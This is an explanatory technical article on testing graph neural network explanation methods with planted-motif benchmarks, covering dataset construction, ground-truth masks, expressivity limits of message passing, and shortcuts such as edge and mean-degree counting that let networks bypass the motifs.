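# Testing graph neural network explanations with planted motifs

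## What the planted-motif test is and what it assumes

The planted-motif test is a method for judging explanations of graph neural networks (GNNs), which are neural networks that make predictions about graphs. A researcher generates artificial graphs, attaches a small pattern of fixed shape, called a motif, to each one, and uses the motif to determine the label. The researcher trains a GNN to predict the labels, then runs an explainer on the trained network. The explainer is a separate method that scores parts of the input by their importance to a prediction, and the researcher checks whether the high scores fall on the motif. The researcher knows what determines the label in these graphs, whereas people rarely know which parts of a real graph should matter. But the network may rely on something else to predict the label, and the test is less useful the more it does.

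### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Nodes can carry features, such as a code for the chemical element. In several of the artificial benchmarks, the features carry no information, so the network can base its predictions only on the pattern of connections. In node classification, the network predicts a label for each node, while in graph classification it predicts one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

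Most GNNs compute by message passing. Every node starts with its features as its representation, and each layer of the network updates that representation from those of the node's neighbours. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, write layer $\ell$ for a node $v$ as

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Upd}\Big(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\; \mathrm{Agg}\big(\{\!\{\,\mathrm{Msg}(h_v^{(\ell-1)}, h_u^{(\ell-1)}) : u \in \mathcal{N}_v \,\}\!\}\big)\Big).$$

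Here $\mathcal{N}_v$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and the double braces denote a multiset, a collection in which repeats count but order does not. Msg computes a message from each neighbour, Agg combines the messages with an order-independent operation (a sum, a mean or a maximum), and Upd merges the result with the node's previous representation. For node classification, a small classifier is applied to each node's final representation. For graph classification, the network first pools all the nodes' representations into a single vector, which is then classified.

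Each layer of a graph neural network passes information one hop, so a network with $L$ layers predicts a node's label using only what lies within $L$ hops of it. This region is the node's receptive field, and a correct explanation of the prediction cannot include anything outside it. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, give the simplest case, a one-layer network on a line of nodes $u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow \dots \leftarrow u_n$. Only $u_1$ and $u_2$ can affect the prediction at $u_1$, so an explanation that marks the rest of the line is wrong, whatever rule assigned the labels. The same limit applies to motifs. Opposite corners of a three-by-three grid are four hops apart, so a three-layer network classifying one corner receives no information from the other. A mask that explains the prediction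 by marking the whole grid therefore includes two edges that carried nothing to it.

### What an explainer returns

An explainer takes a trained network and an input graph and returns an explanation mask, which has one score for each node, edge or feature. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) calls a mask soft if its scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and hard if they can only be 0 or 1. Thresholding turns a soft mask into a hard one, for example by setting the ten highest edge scores to 1 and the rest to 0.

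Most explainers in this literature are post hoc, meaning that they probe a trained network without changing it. Self-explainable GNNs instead produce an explanation as part of making a prediction. Azzolin and colleagues describe them as two modules, a detector that picks out a subgraph and a classifier that predicts from that subgraph alone. This design does not guarantee that the subgraph is a correct explanation, because the detector may pass on features computed by message passing over the whole graph instead of the original ones, and these can carry information from outside the subgraph.

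Five post-hoc methods recur in tests on planted motifs. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method of the same name, which uses gradient descent to learn a soft mask over the edges, and optionally the features, of one input. The mask is optimized so that the masked graph still yields the original prediction, while a penalty keeps the mask small. The method learns a new mask for each prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which instead trains one small network on many predictions at once. That network computes an edge's importance from the representations of its two end nodes, and it can score new graphs without further training.

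*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches through connected subgraphs by pruning nodes step by step. The method scores each candidate by its approximate Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that here measures the average change in the model's output when the subgraph joins different groups of nearby nodes.

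The remaining two methods came from outside the graph literature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which moves the input along a straight line from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up the gradient of the output along the way. The scores sum to the difference between the outputs at the two ends. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for image networks. On graphs, CAM scores a node by applying the final classifier's weights for a class to that node's last representation.

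### Plausible and faithful explanations

The planted-motif test directly measures an explanation's plausibility, but not its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper's example is a system with an added component that is trained on human-written reasons to generate reasons for the system's decisions. These reasons may well convince people, but nothing guarantees that they describe what the system did. In work on graphs, plausibility is defined more narrowly as the agreement between the explanation mask and a ground-truth mask, which is the benchmark's marking of the nodes or edges that belong to the motif.

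Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if it is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary. It is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph changes the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does. Measures used in practice relax these conditions by testing only certain changes and recording how far the output moves. One reason to relax them is that, as Azzolin and colleagues prove, a strictly faithful explanation is completely uninformative for ordinary GNNs whose layers lose no information.

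Suppose half the graphs contain a "house", a square with a triangular roof, and the other half contain a cycle of five nodes. Each motif is attached to a random graph, and all the random graphs have the same number of edges. Both motifs have five nodes, but the house has six edges and the cycle has five, so a graph with a house has exactly one more edge in total. A GNN can count edges with a single layer by adding up the number of neighbours over all nodes. A network could therefore classify every graph correctly by learning only a threshold on this count, without recognising either motif.

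Suppose one mask for one of the network's "house" predictions marks the six edges of the house. This mask is perfectly plausible and passes a simple test of necessity, since removing any house edge flips the prediction. But removing any other edge flips it too, so the mask is not sufficient and not faithful. A second mask gives every edge in the graph the same score. It describes this network correctly but does no better than chance against the ground truth.

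### The four steps and the missing premise

Ying and colleagues introduced the test in the form that later work adopted. Their 2019 paper presented four node-classification benchmarks, BA-Shapes, BA-Community, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, built by attaching copies of a house, a cycle or a grid to a random graph or a tree. In 2020, Luo and colleagues added BA-2Motifs, a graph-classification benchmark in which graphs in one class contain a house and graphs in the other contain a five-node cycle. Both papers treat explanation as edge classification, with the motif's edges as positives and all other edges as negatives. The explainer should score the positives higher.

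Fontanesi and colleagues describe the procedure that has since become usual. A researcher chooses or generates a dataset in which every graph comes with a ground-truth mask, then trains a GNN that reaches high accuracy on test graphs. The explainer runs on the trained network and a set of test graphs and returns a mask for each graph. The researcher then measures how well each mask matches the ground truth and averages the results over the dataset. Longa and colleagues also restrict the test to predictions that the network gets right, because it would make little sense to expect the explanation of a wrong prediction to show the motif of the true class.

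High accuracy does real work in this procedure. It is there to license the step from what determines the label to what the network uses. Written out, the inference runs:

1. The motif determines the label.
2. The trained model predicts the label.
3. Therefore the model uses the motif.

The conclusion does not follow. The first premise, that the motif determines the label, describes how someone made the dataset. The second, that the model predicts the label, means that its outputs agree with the labels on the graphs in that dataset. Any function that agrees with those labels satisfies both premises, including the edge counter above. The conclusion needs a further premise, roughly that nothing else the model could compute from these graphs predicts the label equally well. A property that violates this premise is called a shortcut.

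Papers in this literature seldom state the further premise that the model's predictions depend on the motif. Luo and colleagues write that the labels "are determined by the motifs, which are treated as ground truth explanations". The motifs are ground truth for the labels, but the explanations are supposed to explain the model's predictions. Fontanesi and colleagues define the ground truth as a motif "whose presence determines the prediction", although the dataset guarantees only that the motif determines the label. Longa and colleagues are more careful. They define plausibility by reference to a concept "that an accurate GNN is expected to have learned", which leaves open the possibility that the GNN hasn't learned it.

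The premise about accuracy is also sometimes weaker than it looks. Ying and colleagues trained their networks to at least 95% accuracy on the node-classification datasets. Luo and colleagues report test accuracies of 1.00 on BA-2Motifs and 0.99 on Tree-Cycles, but 0.94 on Tree-Grid and 0.93 on BA-Community. On the last two datasets, the network does not compute the labelling rule exactly. Even perfect accuracy rules out only functions that disagree with the labels somewhere on the tested graphs.

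The shortcut may also lie inside the motif. Two nodes in a house have three neighbours within the motif, while no node in a cycle does. A network could identify houses by this feature alone. A faithful mask would then mark only part of the house and score lower than a mask that marks all of it. The problem could be worse for the cycle class. With only two classes, a network that recognises houses can output "cycle" whenever it finds no house. That prediction is based on the absence of a house, so a mask over the cycle's edges misrepresents it.

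Sundararajan and colleagues met the same difficulty with images before anyone had planted a motif in a graph. One way to evaluate an explanation of an image classifier is to draw a box around the object and compute how much of the importance falls inside. They object that the surroundings may also contribute to the prediction. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, their own method also highlighted the leaf, which could be an error of the method or a sign that the network used the leaf. They report that they could think of no empirical evaluation that could distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving explanation method, so they argued from axioms instead.

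A planted motif improves on the box because whoever builds the graph controls the rest of it and can try to remove other cues. If some cue remains, a low score is as ambiguous as it was with the box, since the explainer may have failed or may have correctly reported that the model used something else. A high score can also mislead, because some explainers favour small connected subgraphs such as motifs. SubgraphX considers only small connected subgraphs. When Ying and colleagues extracted subgraphs from GNNExplainer's masks, they set the size limit to that of the true motif and kept the connected piece around the node being explained. If that node is in a house motif, the piece is likely to include much of the house, even if the network's prediction depends on something else.

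### What a network can mean by a cycle

A model might not use the motif, and for some motifs one can prove that a standard GNN cannot recognise the shape itself. The proof uses Weisfeiler–Leman (WL) colouring, a procedure for testing whether two graphs have the same structure.

The procedure first colours each node according to its features. In every round, each node then gets a new colour that encodes its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours. Nodes that shared a colour can therefore get different colours, and the procedure stops when a round separates no more nodes. This takes at most about $n$ rounds for a graph of $n$ nodes. Two graphs with different final colour counts must differ in structure, but graphs with the same counts may still differ.

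Message passing follows the same pattern, with learned functions in place of the recolouring. Two nodes of the same colour start with the same features and receive the same multiset of messages in each layer, so the network must give them the same representation, however its parameters are set. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that GNNs of this type are at most as powerful as the WL test in telling graphs apart, and it constructs a network, the Graph Isomorphism Network, that reaches the limit. In the notation of a recent survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), the bound on a network $f$ is

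$$f(G_1) \neq f(G_2) \implies \mathrm{WL}(G_1) \neq \mathrm{WL}(G_2).$$

*On the Expressive Power of Subgraph Graph Neural Networks* (2025) states that the WL test distinguishes two graphs if and only if some message-passing GNN produces different outputs for them.

A cycle of six nodes and a graph made of two separate triangles both have six nodes and six edges. If all nodes have identical features, they all start with the same colour, say white. Every node in either graph has two white neighbours, so the first round gives all twelve nodes the same new colour. The second round does so again, and the procedure stops with six nodes of one colour in each graph. No message-passing GNN can give different outputs for the two graphs, even though only one contains triangles.

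The example generalises to other cycle lengths and other graph properties. *A Novel Higher-order Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Convolution* (2020) compares a graph made only of triangles with a graph of the same size made only of cycles of length $m$, and concludes that even 2-GNNs, a variant that passes messages between pairs of nodes, cannot detect cycles of any length. According to *Distance-Restricted Folklore Weisfeiler-Leman GNNs with Provable Cycle Counting Power* (2023), standard message-passing networks cannot count cycles of any length. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists other properties that these networks cannot decide, including the length of the shortest cycle.

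A six-cycle and a pair of triangles can still be indistinguishable to a GNN when they are planted in a larger graph. Suppose we join a node in any base graph to two opposite corners of a six-cycle and, in a second copy of the base graph, join the same node to one corner of each of two triangles. In both graphs, each corner joined to the base node has that node and two plain corners as neighbours, and each plain corner has one joined corner and one plain corner as neighbours. The colours therefore agree throughout, and a GNN gives the same output for both graphs.

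The benchmarks in use do not contain such pairs, and the theory does not imply that these benchmarks are hard to learn. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* notes that the WL test separates any two trees of different structure, and that it separates random graphs with a probability that approaches one as the graphs grow. A GNN can tell a house from a five-node cycle because the two differ in how many neighbours their nodes have. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* also mentions three ways around the bound, which are encodings of each node's position, random features that make identical nodes distinguishable, and networks that run on the subgraph around each node. But the original tests used plain message-passing networks, so the bound still limits what "the model detects the cycle" can mean in those tests.

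Such a network computes a node's representation from the tree produced by walking outward from the node, step by step, and listing the nodes met, with repeats. On a cycle, the two directions of the walk eventually meet, but the meeting point appears in the tree twice, as if it were two different nodes. Consider a six-node cycle attached to a tree by one edge, and the node on the cycle opposite the point of attachment. With uninformative features, a three-layer network of the form given earlier assigns this node the same representation as the middle node of a plain seven-node chain. The network cannot detect that the cycle closes, but it can detect that the node's surroundings look like a stretch of chain. If the dataset contains no long chains outside the cycles, that is enough to predict the label.

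Tree-Cycles is a dataset of this kind. Its base graph is a balanced binary tree, where leaves have one neighbour, inner nodes have three, and only the root has two. Nodes on a cycle have two neighbours, except at the point of attachment. If each cycle is attached to the tree by a single edge, the rule "two neighbours means cycle" classifies close to nine in ten nodes correctly. It fails mainly at the points of attachment and at leaves that carry a cycle. A second layer, which adds information about how many neighbours each neighbour has, can correct nearly all of these errors. A network can therefore reach a test accuracy of 0.99 on Tree-Cycles by comparing local neighbour counts, but the ground-truth mask marks all six edges of the cycle as the reason for the prediction.

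## Building the graphs and marking the correct answer

The rule "two neighbours means cycle" works on Tree-Cycles because of how the generator builds the dataset. The ground-truth mask also depends on choices about which parts of a graph count as the correct explanation. The original papers don't specify several of these choices, and the programs that generate the datasets implement them differently.

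### Growing a base graph and attaching a motif

Four of the six standard benchmarks plant their motifs in Barabási–Albert (BA) graphs, which grow one node at a time. Each new node comes with a fixed number of edges, $m$, and the generator connects them to $m$ different existing nodes. It picks node $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of neighbours that node $i$ already has. Under this rule, preferential attachment, nodes with many neighbours gain still more. A few early nodes become hubs, while most later nodes keep close to $m$ neighbours. In the usual implementation, a finished graph of $n$ nodes has $m(n-m)$ edges, which makes 1,475 for 300 nodes and $m=5$. With $m=1$, every new node adds a single edge, which cannot close a cycle, so the graph is a tree with $n-1$ edges.

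To attach a motif, the generator adds the motif's nodes and internal edges, then connects one motif node to one base node with an edge. Programs differ in which two nodes they join. Ying and colleagues attach motifs to randomly selected base nodes. DGL, a software library that rebuilds their datasets, spaces the motifs evenly, with a house on every third base node of BA-Shapes. It numbers the nodes in the order they were added, and the last 62 of the 300 base nodes never get a house.

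DGL attaches each house to the base graph by a shoulder, one of the two nodes where the roof meets the walls. GOOD, a benchmark suite for graph learning, attaches it by the top of the roof. The generator in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.explainer_dataset* picks a random node of the motif. The top of a house therefore has two neighbours in DGL's graphs and three in GOOD's, before any random edges are added. A network that learns to recognise house nodes by their neighbour counts in one program's graphs may fail on another's.

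### The recipes of the six benchmarks

Each of Ying and colleagues' four datasets is a single large graph whose nodes the network must classify. In BA-Shapes, a node's class is its position in a house (top, middle or bottom), and base nodes form a fourth class. BA-Community links two such graphs with random edges, and the network must identify both a node's position and which graph it belongs to. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node cycles to a balanced binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids. In both, the two classes are tree and motif.

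BA-2Motifs and BA-MultiShapes are collections of small graphs, and each graph has one label. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) introduced BA-MultiShapes, in which a graph may contain any of a house, a grid and a wheel (a ring of nodes that all connect to a central hub). A graph is positive when it contains exactly two of the three. The sizes in the BA-MultiShapes row below come from Debian's copy of *ba_multi_shapes.py*, the program that loads the dataset.

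| Benchmark | Base | Motifs | Nodes | Edges | Random edges | Classes | Node features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | BA graph, 300 nodes | 80 houses | 700 | 2,055 | 20 | 4: base, top, middle, bottom | constant |
| BA-Community | two BA graphs, 300 nodes each | 160 houses | 1,400 | 4,460 | 40, plus 350 between the two halves | 8: the same four in each half | 10, drawn from normal distributions |
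| Tree-Cycles | binary tree, 511 nodes | 60 six-node cycles | 871 | 975 | about 9 | 2: tree, cycle | constant |
| Tree-Grid | binary tree, 511 nodes | 80 three-by-three grids | 1,231 | 1,705 | 155 | 2: tree, grid | constant |
| BA-2Motifs (1,000 graphs) | BA graph, 20 nodes | one house or one five-node cycle | 25 per graph | 25 or 26 per graph | none in the recipe | 2: house, cycle | constant |
| BA-MultiShapes (1,000 graphs) | BA graph | combinations of house, grid and wheel | 40 per graph | about 43.5 per graph | not stated | 2: exactly two motifs, any other number | 10 |

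The table counts each edge once. Luo and colleagues count each edge twice, once in each direction, so they list 4,110 edges for BA-Shapes. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) lists 2,055.

Some of these sizes contradict the papers' own descriptions. With five edges per new node, as in DGL, the base of BA-Shapes has 1,475 edges. The 80 houses add 480 edges and joining them to the base adds 80, which leaves 20 random edges in the published total of 2,055. But Ying and colleagues specify $0.1N$ random edges, which is 70 if $N$ is the number of nodes, and *GCExplainer* (2021) repeats that number. DGL adds 1% of the existing number of edges, which gives exactly the published total.

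The same subtraction gives 155 random edges for Tree-Grid, or 10% of the existing edges. For BA-Community, the total matches two copies of BA-Shapes plus 350 edges between them. DGL's default settings for BA-Community use four edges per new node, so they yield only 3,872 edges and would not reproduce that total.

The paper's recipe for Tree-Cycles has 80 cycles, but the 871-node graph has room for only 60 after subtracting the tree's 511 nodes. DGL's default is also 60. With one edge joining each cycle to the tree, the graph would have 930 edges, but Luo and colleagues report the equivalent of 975, and Villia and colleagues report 971. DGL's code accounts for the extra edges. It adds 1% random edges and, with a probability of one half, joins each cycle to the tree by a second edge.

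When two edges connect a planted cycle to the tree, they create another loop that runs through the tree. The tree nodes on that loop are still labelled "tree", because only membership of a planted six-node cycle counts. The second edges also give more cycle nodes a third neighbour. On DGL's layout, they lower the accuracy of the two-neighbour rule from about 90% to about 85%, ignoring random edges.

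Random edges are meant to add noise to the task, and their number varies widely between datasets. On average, each grid in Tree-Grid has about two random edge ends attached to it and each house in BA-Community has nearly three, compared with about 0.3 for each house in BA-Shapes. Luo and colleagues' networks made more mistakes on Tree-Grid and BA-Community than on Tree-Cycles, and the random edges may be part of the reason.

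### A BA-2Motifs graph, edge by edge

Luo and colleagues give neither the size of the base graphs in BA-2Motifs nor the number of edges per new node. Their text describes 800 graphs, but their table of sizes lists 1,000, which matches the dataset in circulation. The table also lists 25,000 nodes, or 25 per graph. Each motif has five nodes, so each base graph has 20.

Suppose each new node is added with one edge. Nodes 1 and 2 start out joined, and node 3 connects to either with equal probability. If it connects to node 1, node 1 then has two neighbours and the others have one each, so node 4 connects to node 1 with probability one half. This continues until the base has 20 nodes and 19 edges.

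The motif consists of nodes 21 to 25. One edge joins node 21 to a base node, say node 7. The edges 21–22, 22–23, 23–24, 24–25 and 25–21 form a five-node cycle, so the graph has $19+1+5=25$ edges. Adding the edge 22–25 turns the cycle into a house with node 21 at the top of the roof and brings the total to 26.

If half the graphs contain a house, the average is 25.5 edges, and Villia and colleagues report 25.49. They also built a version with a third class, in which the motif is a clique of five nodes (every pair joined, so ten edges). The recipe gives an average of 27 edges for that version, and they report 27.06. Luo and colleagues' table implies 25.70 edges per graph for the original dataset, about 200 more in total than the recipe gives, so some graphs may depart from it. But a denser base would have far too many edges. The base alone would have 36 with $m=2$ and 75 with $m=5$, the default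 in GOOD's generator. PyTorch Geometric describes its copy of the dataset, *torch_geometric.datasets.BA2MotifDataset*, as pre-computed from the official implementation, so most users never run a generator or see the $m$ setting.

Given this count, the edge-counting network described earlier would succeed on BA-2Motifs. A house is a five-node cycle with an extra edge across it, so five of its six edges have counterparts in every graph of the other class, and only the crossing edge separates the classes. The ground-truth mask nevertheless marks all six edges, which locates the planted region. Removing the crossing edge is the smallest change that would turn the graph into a member of the other class. An explainer that returns only that edge has therefore found something true about the labelling rule, but it recovers only a sixth of the marked edges.

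The overlap can also create wrong labels. In another of their variants, Villia and colleagues remove a single edge from the motif in one third of the BA-2Motifs graphs and assign these graphs to a third class, "incomplete motifs". Removing the crossing edge from a house leaves a five-node cycle, so the graph is indistinguishable from one labeled "cycle".

### Nodes, edges and the edge between motif and base

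PyTorch Geometric's generator produces a node mask and an edge mask. The masks are 1 for every node and edge inside a motif and 0 for everything else, including the edge that joins the motif to the base.

A node mask suits methods that score nodes, such as class activation mapping, or select sets of nodes, such as SubgraphX. In BA-2Motifs, however, it marks five nodes in either class and cannot represent the crossing edge. An edge mask can, but comparing node scores with it requires converting them to edge scores. For one of their baselines, Luo and colleagues gave each edge the average score of its two end nodes. With this conversion, a perfect node mask gives 1 for the motif's edges, 0.5 for the joining edge and 0 for the rest, which is still a perfect ranking. In BA-Shapes, though, a random edge may connect two nodes of the same house, and it would also score 1 although the ground truth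 marks it 0.

"Edge" also has two meanings in an edge mask. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, point out that message passing treats an undirected edge as two arcs, one for each direction. An explainer may score the arcs separately or add their scores into one score per edge. Suppose a three-layer network classifies a node in a six-node cycle that a single edge joins to its tree. The two arcs that lead into the node opposite the classified one cannot influence the prediction, because a message would need one layer to reach that node and three more to return. A mask over arcs that marks the whole cycle therefore includes two arcs, out of twelve, that cannot matter, whereas each of the six undirected edges has at least one arc that could.

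Leaving the joining edge unmarked agrees with the labelling rule, since a house remains a house without its connection to the base. But the edge gives one shoulder of each DGL house a fourth neighbour, and a network may learn to rely on that. The usual marking slightly lowers an explainer's score for including the joining edge, while a mask that counted the edge would raise it.

### One motif or all of them

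BA-Shapes contains 80 houses, and PyTorch Geometric's mask marks all of them. To test the explanation of one node's class, a researcher must reduce this mask either to the house that contains the node or to every motif edge in the node's receptive field.

For house nodes and a three-layer network, the two options nearly always agree. In DGL's and PyTorch Geometric's graphs, each base node carries at most one house, so the shortest path from a node in one house to another house crosses a joining edge, at least one base edge and a second joining edge. That takes three steps, which puts the edges inside the second house a fourth step away, outside the receptive field. If a random edge shortens the path or the network has a fourth layer, the second option may mark parts of another house that do not affect the node's label. The first option therefore tests whether the explainer can separate the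 relevant copy of a motif from others nearby, while the second gives full credit to an explainer that highlights anything house-shaped.

For base nodes the options disagree more often, and neither is satisfactory. A base node lies in no house, so the first option marks nothing. The second may mark houses attached to the node or its neighbours, as if they were the reason the node is *not* part of a house. A network can recognise a base node more simply by its number of neighbours, since nearly every base node in BA-Shapes has at least five, while no house node has more than four before the random edges are added. For a network that does this, the correct explanation is the node's own edges to other base nodes, which both options treat as background.

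### Classes that depend on a missing motif

Luo and colleagues had the same problem with real molecules. In the MUTAG dataset, whose labels indicate whether a compound causes mutations in a bacterium, they treated two chemical groups, NH₂ and NO₂, as the motifs of the mutagenic class. The other class has no motif, so they left its graphs out of the scoring. This avoids a wrong mask, but the score then covers only one of the two classes.

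In BA-MultiShapes, a graph is positive if it contains exactly two of three motifs (a house, a grid and a wheel), so its label depends on which motifs are missing as well as which are present. A graph that contains only a house is negative because it has neither a grid nor a wheel, and a mask over existing edges cannot show that. Marking the house would be wrong, since the house counts towards the positive class. A graph with all three motifs is also negative, but here the motifs can be marked, because removing any one of them would make the graph positive. In a positive graph, a mask over the two motifs is incomplete, since the label also depends on the absence of the third.

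Di Mauro and colleagues list BA-MultiShapes among the benchmarks with edge-level ground truth, but only some of its graphs can have complete ground truth of this kind. Explainers that can add edges as well as remove them can represent a missing motif. Villia and colleagues compare several of these explainers, which have a different purpose: finding a small change to the graph that would alter the prediction.

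The 2022 paper that introduced BA-MultiShapes also found that the trained network did not follow the labelling rule. It presents GLGExplainer, a method that summarises the explanations of many single graphs as one logical formula per class. The formulas almost matched the labelling rule, but they assigned graphs with all three motifs to the positive class. The paper attributes this to the network, which had learned a rule closer to "at least two motifs". Under this rule, any two motifs explain a positive prediction for a graph with three, and the absence of a third no longer matters in a graph with two, so both masks change if the aim is to explain the network. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) praises BA-MultiShapes as a rare setting in which both the labelling logic and the network's behaviour are verifiable, but the 2022 result shows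 that each must be checked separately.

### Rules with two motifs

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) criticized synthetic datasets for containing only simple relationships between graphs and labels, which may not be enough for a comprehensive evaluation. Labeling rules that use several motifs partly address this, but the marked answer must then reflect how the rule combines them.

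If the rule requires two motifs together, the natural mask covers both. This tests whether an explainer returns evidence from separate places. A method that considers only connected subgraphs, such as SubgraphX, must either include the path between the motifs or leave one out. This lowers its score even if it has located the evidence, because its answers must be connected.

If either of two motifs is enough to determine a graph's label, marking both as the correct answer can penalise an explainer that correctly returns only one. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) studies this case with BA-4motifs, a set of 1,000 graphs in which each of two labels has its own two motifs. It proves that the optimal explainer, under the paper's definition of a good explanation and for a classifier with optimal performance, returns one of the motifs present. The paper therefore defines its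 own measure, the motif coverage rate.

A removal test favours marking both motifs. When a graph contains both, deleting one leaves the label unchanged, so neither is necessary by itself, and only deleting both removes the evidence. Benchmark designers therefore have to specify whether an explanation should find one sufficient reason or all of them. Luo and colleagues credit PGExplainer with finding both NO₂ groups in a molecule, which is right only if the aim is to find all of them.

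### Features

All ten features in a BA-2Motifs file have the value 0.1 at every node, so nothing distinguishes an important feature from an irrelevant one. The features are just as uninformative in DGL's versions of BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, where every node has a single feature with the value 1. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a three-layer Graph Isomorphism Network received only the value 1 at each node and still classified all 200 test graphs of BA-2Motifs correctly. These datasets can test whether an explainer finds the right nodes or edges, but they have no correct ranking of features. Scores for a feature at individual nodes can still be used as node scores, because setting a constant feature to zero mainly weakens the messages that the node sends.

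BA-Community is the exception. DGL gives each of its nodes ten random features. The first two have a mean of −1 in one half of the graph and +1 in the other, and the remaining eight have the same distribution in both. An explainer that ranks features should therefore put the first two at the top. Ying and colleagues show that GNNExplainer identifies the important feature for one node of this graph, but their accuracy scores, like Luo and colleagues', cover only edges. The label of a node in a house depends on both its position (top, middle or bottom) and which half of the graph it is in. The edges of the house account only for the position and leave out the features that indicate the half.

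## Checking that the trained model uses the motif

More test data from the same generator cannot show whether a network uses the motif. The edge-counting network described earlier would classify a million new BA-2Motifs graphs without error. Distinguishing it from a network that recognises houses requires graphs that the two classify differently, which the generator never produces.

### Why the ground truth can be wrong for the model

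Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, recommend synthetic graphs for comparing explainers but argue that existing ones have faults that make the comparison unfair. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, groups these faults under four headings: bias terms, redundant evidence, trivial explanations, and the performance and alignment of the network. The last heading covers two problems, a badly trained network and an architecture that does not suit the ground truth.

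A bias term is a constant that a network adds to the score of a class whatever the input. It can make one class the default, as in the network described earlier that answers "cycle" whenever it finds no house. Suppose this network computes

$$s_{\text{house}} = 2h, \qquad s_{\text{cycle}} = 1,$$

where $h$ is 1 if the network finds a house and 0 otherwise, and predicts the class with the higher score. Nothing in a cycle graph contributes to the prediction "cycle", so the correct mask gives every edge the same score. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a real case. The paper introduces a graph network built from decision trees, whose rules a reader can follow directly. On a dataset of houses and cycles, this network learned only what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses". Its explanations were correct for the houses and wrong for the cycles.

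Evidence is redundant when part of the motif is enough to determine the label. On Tree-Cycles, the decision-tree network first finds the nodes with two neighbours and then checks whether a node has such neighbours. For a node on a six-node cycle, this check uses its two neighbours and their neighbours but not the node on the opposite side, which the ground-truth mask also includes.

In BA-Shapes, a network can label the nodes of a house by finding its triangle and its square separately. Among house nodes, only the top is in the triangle but not the square, and only the bottom corners are in the square but not the triangle. The network can also use neighbour counts. On DGL's layout, ignoring random edges, the bottom corners are the only nodes that have two neighbours and are next to another node with two neighbours. Checking this takes three sides of the square and none of the roof, so it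 uses only three of the six edges in the mask.

The third fault is that someone can find the marked answer without using the model. For example, one bottom corner of a DGL house lies diagonally across from the joining edge. The nodes within two steps of it are exactly the five house nodes, and the edges among them are exactly the six house edges. Marking everything within two steps of that corner therefore reproduces the marked answer without running the network. Personalized PageRank refines this idea. A random walker keeps returning to the node being explained, and every other node is scored by how often the walker visits it. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a comparison of explainers for node classification, reports that this method performed best on the common synthetic benchmarks and took the least computing time.

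The motif is just as easy to find in BA-2Motifs, even though there is no node to start from. The base is a tree, so the only cycles in the graph are in the motif. Repeatedly deleting every node that has a single neighbour, until no such node is left, leaves exactly the motif.

A weak network may also rely on the wrong evidence. On DGL's Tree-Cycles graphs, the rule "two neighbours means cycle" is right for about 85% of nodes. If a network has learned only this rule, the faithful explanation of a prediction is the node's own edges, and an explainer that returns only those edges will score poorly because the network is weak. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this can happen even when the ground truth is unique, since a weak predictor may have an entirely different rationale. Scoring only the correct predictions doesn't solve the problem, because most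 of this rule's predictions are correct.

The last fault is in the architecture. If every node has the same features, a one-layer network gives each node a representation that depends only on its number of neighbours, so it cannot learn to recognise the house motif itself. If such a network reaches perfect accuracy on BA-2Motifs by counting edges, the motif mask is the wrong explanation for all its predictions.

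### The mean-degree shortcut

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, looked for mismatches of this kind in networks with perfect accuracy. They used four graph-classification datasets with two classes each, and computed every graph's mean degree, the average number of neighbours per node.

| Dataset | Class 0 | Class 1 | Mean degree, class 0 | Mean degree, class 1 |
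|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | five-node cycle | house | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| BA2grid | no motif | three-by-three grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| GridHouse | grid or house | grid and house | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | at least one blue house | at least one green house | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

In the first three datasets, the two ranges do not overlap, so a single threshold on the mean degree classifies every graph correctly. The figures for BA-2Motifs follow from the recipe, which gives $50/25 = 2.00$ for a cycle graph and $52/25 = 2.08$ for a house graph. If $k_v$ is the number of neighbours of node $v$, a network can apply a threshold of 2.04 by computing

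$$\sum_v (k_v - 2.04),$$

which is $-1$ for every cycle graph and $+1$ for every house graph. Only HouseColors, where the nodes carry colours as features, offers no such shortcut.

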